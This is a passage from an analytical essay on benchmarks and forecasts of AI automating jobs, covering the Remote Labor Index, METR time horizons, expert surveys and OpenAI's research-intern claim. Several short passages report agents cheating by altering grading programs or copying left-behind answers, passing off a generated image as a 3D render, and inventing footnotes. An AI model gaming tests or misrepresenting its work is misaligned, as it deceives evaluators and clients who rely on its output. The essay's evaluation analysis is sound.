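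In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, along with realistic images in rose and yellow gold. In another, the client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

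At launch in October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six projects out of 240. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 available. Across all the agents, evaluators found that 46 per cent of deliverables were of poor quality, 36 per cent were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files. One agent, for example, delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

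The scores have since risen quickly. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. By the ranking of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. That is roughly a doubling every three months, which is also how the Center for AI Safety describes the trend. The trend cannot continue for long, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent.

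Some of the increase came from better conditions for the AI. The launch agents could spend at most $30 on each project and spent $2.34 on average. For the mid-2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and worked on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it.

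Small differences in the ranking don't mean much. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent, a difference of one project. Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 percentage points over both is far too large to be due to chance.

### Why one model scored 39 per cent and 1.7 per cent

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 per cent on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The two teams published their results in the same month.

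| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote up from their own jobs | Mostly complete freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, graphics, floor plans, audio |
| What graders decide | Which product is better | Whether it is as good as the freelancer's and a client would accept it |
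| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Newest best score | Roughly 74% | 41.3% |

The main reason is probably the type of work. GDPval contains a lot of writing and spreadsheet work, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Much of the remaining work requires an agent to operate design or video software, look at the result and notice what is wrong with it, which the agents tested at launch did badly. Their few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and data collection. Mazeika and colleagues do not think the two tests conflict. In their view, GDPval shows that AI could help people in many professions, but not that it can complete whole projects.

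The evidence that project length is the explanation is mixed. On GDPval, models win less often as tasks get longer. On the Remote Labor Index, their success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time the work took a person increases. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Because of this mismatch, the Center for AI Safety decided against calculating time horizons from the index.

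Grading probably explains some of the gap as well. When experts often disagree about which of two products is better, even a weak model wins some comparisons. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed with one another 94 per cent of the time, partly because failures were so obvious. Staff also rechecked every project that evaluators had passed.

### Tests that check the result directly

Other tests don't compare the AI's output with a human's. In SWE-Lancer, OpenAI researchers tested whether language models could earn $1 million from real freelance software engineering work, much like the test that Suleyman proposed. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers more occupations, with 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Each task is a long piece of professional work with a verifiable outcome.

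The best model on its leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 per cent of the tasks but has an average score of 77.4 per cent. The score appears to give credit for partly finished work, which would mean that agents complete most of the work on many tasks they fail. A client may not pay for a bookkeeping job that is only mostly done. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both pass 43.4 per cent of the tasks, but the leaderboard lists running times of 61 hours for Kimi and 177 for Opus. One could therefore meet a milestone with a cost condition while the other does not.

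### Epoch AI's objection

By February 2026 models had caught up with GDPval's experts, but the effect on the economy was still small. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by a staff member at the research group Epoch AI, concludes that GDPval falls short as an early sign of automation, despite the money and expert time that went into it. The article attributes this to a problem that most benchmarks share. Researchers want to run them quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with a clear end point, while much real work is messy and open-ended.

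The author proposes that people pick three tasks from their own jobs, spend up to an hour trying to get an AI to do each, and repeat this regularly. When the author tried it, Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but the site's predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about forty comments. ChatGPT's browser agent copied most of another article onto a publishing site, then invented the footnotes. For each task, the author gave AI an even chance of succeeding between late 2027 and early 2029.

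Success on all three would not end the author's job. If Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording, which had been a minor part of the work. People often cannot identify the next obstacle until they reach it, so anyone who treats a job as "just" one activity and predicts when AI will manage that activity will tend to expect automation too early.

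The argument from the economy is the weakest. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval because economic effects lag behind what a technology can do, as they did with electricity and computers, so they would expect little economic change in the first few months after parity. They also describe GDPval as a first, limited sample of knowledge work. The complaint about clean tasks is stronger, and GDPval's own experiment with shorter prompts supports it. That complaint applies less to the Remote Labor Index, which uses slow and expensive human grading, but the index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. The Remote Labor Index paper acknowledges that an AI with an automation rate of 100 per cent might still do worse than people at the excluded kinds of work.

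The author's method has limits too, since it relies on one person's judgement of three tasks, chosen because they seemed hard for AI. A more skilled user might have got better results. The method is most useful for finding what a benchmark leaves out. For example, copying footnotes between websites is easy for an office worker, but few people would think to include it in a test of professional skill.

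### What a test of the intern milestone would need

None of these tests could settle whether an AI has reached the intern milestone, because they don't include scores for interns. Reliable scores for people of any kind are scarce. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, collected published human results on a range of benchmarks and placed them on the same scale as AI models. It found only two to four results for most groups of people. On one set of difficult science questions, two samples of experts scored 81 and 70 per cent, and one score for hard mathematics problems came from a single PhD student.

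The lab could sort people into only four levels: average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts and top performers. It wanted to separate second-year PhD students from senior researchers but lacked the data. An intern, who falls somewhere between a generalist and an expert, would be even harder to place. When the lab included tests of common sense, average people came out above the experts, because most of the average people's results came from those tests, which are hard for AI. The lab concluded that models had overtaken domain experts on technical benchmarks in 2025. When a reader objected that domain experts were still employable, the lab replied that it was claiming only that models were more accurate on closed sets of questions.

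A test of the milestone would have to give interns and the AI the same assignments, files and amount of help, and record the interns' failures too. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use a human standard that a professional finished and reviewers approved, so the human effectively always passes. Treating that standard as the level of an ordinary intern would make interns look much better than they are.

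Some assignments should be vague at the start, and someone who knows the answers should be available to both the intern and the AI. Reviewers should record how serious each failure is as well as whether the work passed. They should be human, at least for now. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 per cent, while human evaluators had scored it at 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. An evaluator could only discover this by opening the 3D file, which the judge could not do reliably.

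All of this would be expensive. Interns vary a lot, so a single attempt at each assignment would provide little information about the median intern. If three interns each spent two days on each of 200 assignments, the work would take 1,200 days, or a twelve-week summer for 20 interns. Using companies' records of which interns' work they accepted in 2024 would be cheaper, but the engineers who accepted it knew whose work it was and may have fixed some of it themselves. The companies would also have to share private code, and the testers would have to keep most of it secret to keep it out of training data, as the Remote Labor Index does with 230 of its 240 projects.

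## Forecasting when the milestone will be reached

Nobody has yet run such a test on interns, so forecasts of the intern milestone have to rely on other evidence. Some forecasters extend a measured trend in what AI can do to the level of the milestone. Others ask people who follow AI when they expect it. Trends in software work currently point to the late 2020s, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates from 2047 to 2116 for much broader milestones.

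### How METR measures a time horizon

Most forecasters extend the trend in time horizon, a measure that the testing group METR introduced in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and used the average time of those who succeeded as the length of the task. Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

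Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each agent's results. Written without logarithms, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR's 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives p = 0.8.

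Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The curve gives it an 81 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and about a 70 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task. If extended, the curve would put its 95 per cent horizon at about five minutes, but Kwa and colleagues warn that they have too few tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence.

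A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A 50 per cent horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, so an agent may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learnt which tasks it always succeeded at could hand those over completely.

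The choice between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons can change how fast AI seems to be improving. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for recent models, using METR's data as of October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
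| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon rose by four minutes. Both changes are uncertain because the intervals are wide. But someone forecasting a milestone that requires a high success rate would have seen almost no progress in a release that other people took as a sign of acceleration.

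### From a time horizon to a date

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that the horizon doubled fairly steadily, about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. If that continues, the time to get from one horizon to a longer one is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longer horizon to the shorter one.

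In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours at least. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, so a horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a month.

The date then depends on the doubling time. When METR (2026) updated its tests in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table uses 89 days, an intermediate figure of four months, and the original seven months. The last column repeats the calculation for an 80 per cent horizon of three hours, which needs 5.8 doublings.

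| Doubling time | One month at 50%, from 16 hours | One month at 80%, from 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 17 months (August 2027) |
| 4 months | 13.5 months (spring 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 41 months (August 2029) |

The 80 per cent starting point is slightly cautious. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, gives Mythos Preview four hours at that success rate. Starting from four hours would bring the middle date forward by less than two months. The choice of doubling time changes the date by 14 months in one column and two years in the other.

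There is a reasonable argument that the fastest rate won't last. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and links the speedup to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from attempts that a computer can grade. AI companies could increase spending on this training quickly because they started from a small amount. Once it takes a large share of their computing budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The analysis forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

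The same method gives a rough date for the intern milestone, which requires reviewers to accept 70 per cent of the work. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 70 per cent horizon of about 2.9 hours in February 2026. If every assignment takes an intern two days, or 16 hours, the horizon would have to double 2.5 more times to reach 16 hours. At four months per doubling, that would happen in December 2026, but this date is much too early if agents do worse on real assignments than on METR's tasks.

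### Too few long tasks, and how to score cheating

The first weakness is in the starting point. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR used estimates for the rest. To locate the point where an agent succeeds half the time, testers also need tasks that it usually fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. METR's confidence interval at the time ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which applies to the starting point in the calculation above.

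Changing the tasks also changes the estimates, even for the same models. When METR moved to the 228-task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Errors of this kind affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If the tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time stays about the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) confirmed this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by redoing METR's analysis with uncertain human times. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises AI horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent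 in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time, so over several years an error in the level matters less to a forecaster than a wrong doubling time.

The slope may also be too steep for forecasting. METR's formula assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the first step is much easier than the second. Leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023, with a time horizon of about four minutes, and o1 at the end of 2024, with one of about 40 minutes. A doubling time that includes those years may be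 too short for later progress.

Cheating is harder to correct for. An agent can pass a task by changing the program that grades it or by copying an answer left in the files. METR searches for such attempts with language models and keywords, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. In June 2026, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

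The way testers count cheating can change an agent's success rate a lot. In a made-up example, an agent attempts 20 long tasks, solves 9 honestly, passes 5 by cheating and fails 6. Its success rate is 70 per cent (14 of 20) if cheating counts as success, 45 per cent (9 of 20) if it counts as failure, and 60 per cent (9 of 15) if the testers leave those tasks out. An employer would treat cheating as failure, so 45 per cent is the best match for a job milestone. But the agent might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat, in which case 45 per cent understates its ability.

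### Tasks that are easier to check than real work

METR needs tasks that software can mark, and these differ from most of what people do at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited budget, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark indicates almost nothing about whether AI will replace human knowledge workers, and criticises METR for relying on a small sample of people who resemble its own staff.

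METR's own research supports the criticism of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness" and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Lower performance with the same rate of improvement only delays the milestone. But none of their tasks were messy enough to show whether agents would improve at that rate on a whole job.

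In November 2026 METR published an updated set of evaluations, presented by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the difference, because it works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as with code and mathematics.

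METR's human times may also be too long. METR timed contractors who were new to each task, and when it compared them with people who maintained the software in question, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Using the maintainers' times would make an AI's horizon 5 to 18 times shorter, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at a four-month doubling time. This matters a great deal for an automated coder, which has to replace experienced staff, but less for the intern milestone, because METR compares its human times with those of a new hire or a freelancer, and an intern is closer to a new hire than to a maintainer.

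AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own work, which allow a more direct comparison. From these, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If agents improved at the same rate on real work as on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by five doublings, or about 20 months. Naam doubts that the rates are the same, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

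The same company's figures look more favourable at lower success rates. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, the horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. The main disagreement is whether performance at high success rates, which matters most for handing over a job, is improving as quickly.

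These figures make December 2026 look unrealistic for the intern milestone. The calculation required 70 per cent success on 16-hour assignments, and two months earlier OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Research tasks at OpenAI are probably harder than a software intern's assignments, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall, but 2027 or 2028 still fits the evidence better.

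*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Epoch found that none of them, including the top two on its index of general capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project uses these trends to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its software engineers. Its forecasters first choose the time horizon that such a system would need, then estimate the "effective compute" needed to reach it. Effective compute is the computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They then forecast how quickly it will grow, allowing for AI speeding up the research that produces better algorithms.

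According to the first-quarter 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount, and his central assumptions give November 2029. A later revision of the model, which added evidence about research speed-ups and revenue, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

These dates rely on progress speeding up, and extrapolating at current doubling times gives later ones. Kokotajlo requires an 80 per cent horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Reaching that from Naam's figure of four hours for Mythos Preview takes nine doublings. At Kokotajlo's current doubling time of four months, they would take three years and end in early 2029, about half a year after his date. Lifland requires 125 years, or about 250,000 working hours, which takes 16 doublings. At his doubling time of 4.5 months, the automated coder would arrive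 in 2032, more than two years after the date his model gives.

Both models therefore assume that doublings will get quicker, and Lifland's depends more on this assumption. If AI speeds up research less than the forecasters expect, or if each doubling takes as much effort as the last, his forecast date will be years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

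Their other disagreements are smaller. Lifland thinks it more likely that the trend will slow to a pace between its recent and older ones. AI Futures Project told a reader that using Lifland's doubling time would move Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. Kokotajlo also argues that an automated coder might not need to handle the longest tasks at first if its horizon grows fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks it faces. Lifland said he didn't fully understand that argument. He attributed the rest of the difference to intuition. Progress in coding agents leads Kokotajlo to expect the milestone in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland expects it to take longer.

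### Asking researchers and forecasters

Surveys avoid the difficulties of extrapolation by letting each person weigh the evidence. The best known are AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, which produced the widely separated dates for tasks and occupations. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants. The organisers asked some of them how likely the milestone was by each of several fixed years, and asked others for the year in which it would reach each of several fixed probabilities. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the date at which the average reached 50 per cent.

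The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and an even chance of being able to automate every occupation by 2116. In the 2022 round, those dates were 2060 and 2164. The task date moved 13 years earlier in a single year and the occupation date 48 years earlier, though the two were still 69 years apart. Researchers asked for the probability by a given year also tended to forecast later dates than those asked for the year at a given probability.

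For someone writing a job milestone, these effects are more useful than the dates. The same people could easily give answers decades apart to "When will AI be able to do all of an intern's tasks?" and "When could AI replace interns?" A careful survey would put each question to a different group of respondents and publish both results. If the answers differ greatly, respondents probably don't have a settled view of the milestone, and averaging the two dates would hide that.

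The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked when most panellists would agree that AGI existed, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. An 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, and an even chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, together imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

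On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, the dates are much earlier. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first question requires one system to pass several tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old video game. The second adds a longer Turing test and requires a robot to assemble a model car from its instructions. Both questions are fairly easy to check, but neither tests whether AI can do a job.

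| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than AI coding | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, the "weakly general" version | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A harder set of tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, if this happens by 2100 | 2047 |
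| Experts on the same panel | The same, on the same condition | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could automate every occupation | 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they were asked about different milestones. The table doesn't show how much each factor contributes, because no group answered all the questions. Based on recent test results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress.

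### Writing a question that somebody can settle

A forecaster can only be right or wrong about a job milestone if someone can later determine the answer. For the intern milestone, a question might read: "Before 1 January 2028, will an AI agent pass the intern test?" The rules would then need to include the seven conditions from the definition and a few more:

1. The answer is yes if a group independent of the agent's developer publishes results in which reviewers accepted at least 70 per cent of the agent's attempts.
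2. The answer is no if at least one such test took place and every agent failed.
3. The question is void if nobody ran the test.
4. If the testers correct their results before the deadline, the corrected version counts.

The third rule keeps an untested AI from counting as a failure. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an AI could pass by the deadline, but only a 25 per cent chance that anyone will pay for the test in that case. Without the rule, the forecaster should answer 15 per cent (0.60 × 0.25), and most readers would mistake this pessimism about funding for pessimism about AI. With the rule, the answer concerns only cases in which someone runs the test. That can still mislead if testers wait until they expect an agent to pass, so the question works best when a group commits in advance to a test date.

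A question based on an existing measurement is easier to settle. METR's time horizon seems like an obvious choice, but METR doesn't promise to track every leading model, and it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours until the November update. When METR changes its tasks, its estimates for old models change too. Anyone writing a question such as "Will any model reach a 50 per cent horizon of 167 hours before 2028?" should therefore name the version of the test, say what happens if METR replaces it, and specify whether the estimate itself or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach 167 hours.

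Comparing AI spending with payroll, as a reader of the AI Futures Project proposed, could be badly misleading. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day by October, which is $600,000 over a working year. A milestone set where AI spending matched a typical salary would already have passed, while OpenAI still described people as a core part of its research.

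OpenAI has also asked its researchers something close to the choice that defines an automated coder. It asked what they would give up to keep using leading coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. On a naive reading, the automated coder arrives when that figure reaches 100 per cent of the software engineers. But three months without agents is much easier to survive than a permanent ban, and the researchers don't have to carry out the layoffs. Repeating the question every quarter would still produce a trend that forecasters could predict and check, which they can't do with the defining choice because no company faces it.

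### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2016 AI researchers gave even odds that AI could write a good high-school essay by 2026, but students were using ChatGPT for that in early 2023. Some recent forecasts by specialists have also been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would be above 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

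The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours, and she raised her forecast to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. She gave too little weight to the faster trend, although she noted that the newest measurements were very noisy. That noise also makes her forecast hard to judge, since METR's January suite couldn't have distinguished a horizon of 24 hours from one of 40.

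Forecasts of AI's effect on work have a more mixed record. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had systems handling tasks of several months by late 2026. Naam compares this with OpenAI's and Google's real tasks and finds that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks by more than 100 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the speed of research. A METR investigation estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, which Zvi puts several months ahead of the same scenario. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

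Both comparisons can be correct, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks while people handle the long ones. A forecast of task length would then be too optimistic and a forecast of research speed too pessimistic. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but its estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and the low end matches the top of Greenblatt's range. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the increase. If they are right, Greenblatt's forecast of AI's contribution may have been more accurate than it looks.

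## Judging a claim that it has been reached: OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman set OpenAI the targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. That doesn't make the claim false, and OpenAI published enough evidence for outsiders to check the claim against the definition.

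### The promise and the definition

According to Gear Live, Altman promised an "automated research intern", and OpenAI used the same term when it announced success. The announcement added the definition, which covers well-defined research tasks done under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had not compared its system with interns, but readers could easily have concluded that it had. The term suggests a comparison with a person, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that the company had hit its objective of an "intern-level assistant".

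"A few days" may be a demanding condition, since a task that takes a skilled researcher three days could take an intern two weeks. "Well-defined" lowers the bar most. A research intern might start with a question such as "why does the model get worse at arithmetic late in training?", which somebody has to turn into a list of experiments. If the supervisor does that, the system only has to carry them out. "Including" also lowers the bar, because the definition sets no minimum number of longer tasks.

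### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI supported the claim mainly with the figures in this table.

| Figure | How OpenAI obtained it | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use worth over $600 a day for the median researcher and over $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), priced at the rates customers pay | Repeated failures |
| 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Total running time of all agents, divided by eight hours and then by the number of human workdays | Slower agents |
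| A record number of experiments per person in August | Experiments divided by the number of active experimenters | More computing |
| Rising success rates from January to July | An AI classifier's estimate of how long each task would take a person, and its judgement of the outcome | Researchers handing over easier tasks |
| Interventions in over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours | Successful tasks in which a person stepped in at least once, over six months | Researchers supervising more closely |

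The first three figures measure use, and failed attempts use tokens just as successful ones do. The Rundown AI also points out that public prices don't show what OpenAI pays to run the agents. Use was growing in many other places too. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, remarked that 2026 was the year this way of working took off at OpenAI "like pretty much everyone else". One would therefore expect a steep rise in spending at a software company in 2026, whether or not it had built a research intern.

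Use was uneven inside the company too. In August a researcher at the 90th percentile used nearly 12 times as much as the median one, so a minority probably accounts for much of the total running time. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents run, but readers have often misunderstood it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of "research output" for every day that human researchers work. Suppose two agents receive the same bug report. One that fixes the bug in half an hour adds a sixteenth of an agent-workday to the total, while one that works for eight hours and fails adds a whole agent-workday. If OpenAI replaced a slow model with a faster one that did the same work, the figure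 would fall. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure more carefully, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents rather than how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI is cautious about interpreting the increase in experiments. It notes that the increase coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its computing power has grown a great deal since 2025. Agents may have made experiments easier to set up, or researchers may have had more machines to run them on. Neither explanation would show that an agent carried out a few days of research.

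Two less prominent pieces of evidence are more useful because they concern work that people used to do. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knew, they had not moved to another channel run by people. Attendance was also falling at sessions where teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. So agents had probably taken over some technical support, which is a real job but only part of what a research intern does.

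OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code. By August agents were also producing much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. Counting tokens understates planning, since a plan might take one paragraph and a program thousands of lines. But OpenAI says separately that people still set its research priorities. An intern wouldn't set them either, so this evidence fits the claim. The evidence matters more for the 2028 target, which involves a system that chooses its own research questions.

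### The missing days

The success rates are the most relevant figures because they are the only ones that measure whether agents finished the work. However, the longest tasks whose results OpenAI discusses in the announcement would take a person four to eight hours, while the definition includes tasks of a few days.

The classifier adds more uncertainty. It estimated how long each task would take a person, but nobody timed a person doing it. OpenAI also counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and did not publish how many it left out. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks, and the classifier can establish the outcome of 400, of which 200 succeeded. The published success rate would be 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if the other 600 all failed, to 80 per cent, if they all succeeded.

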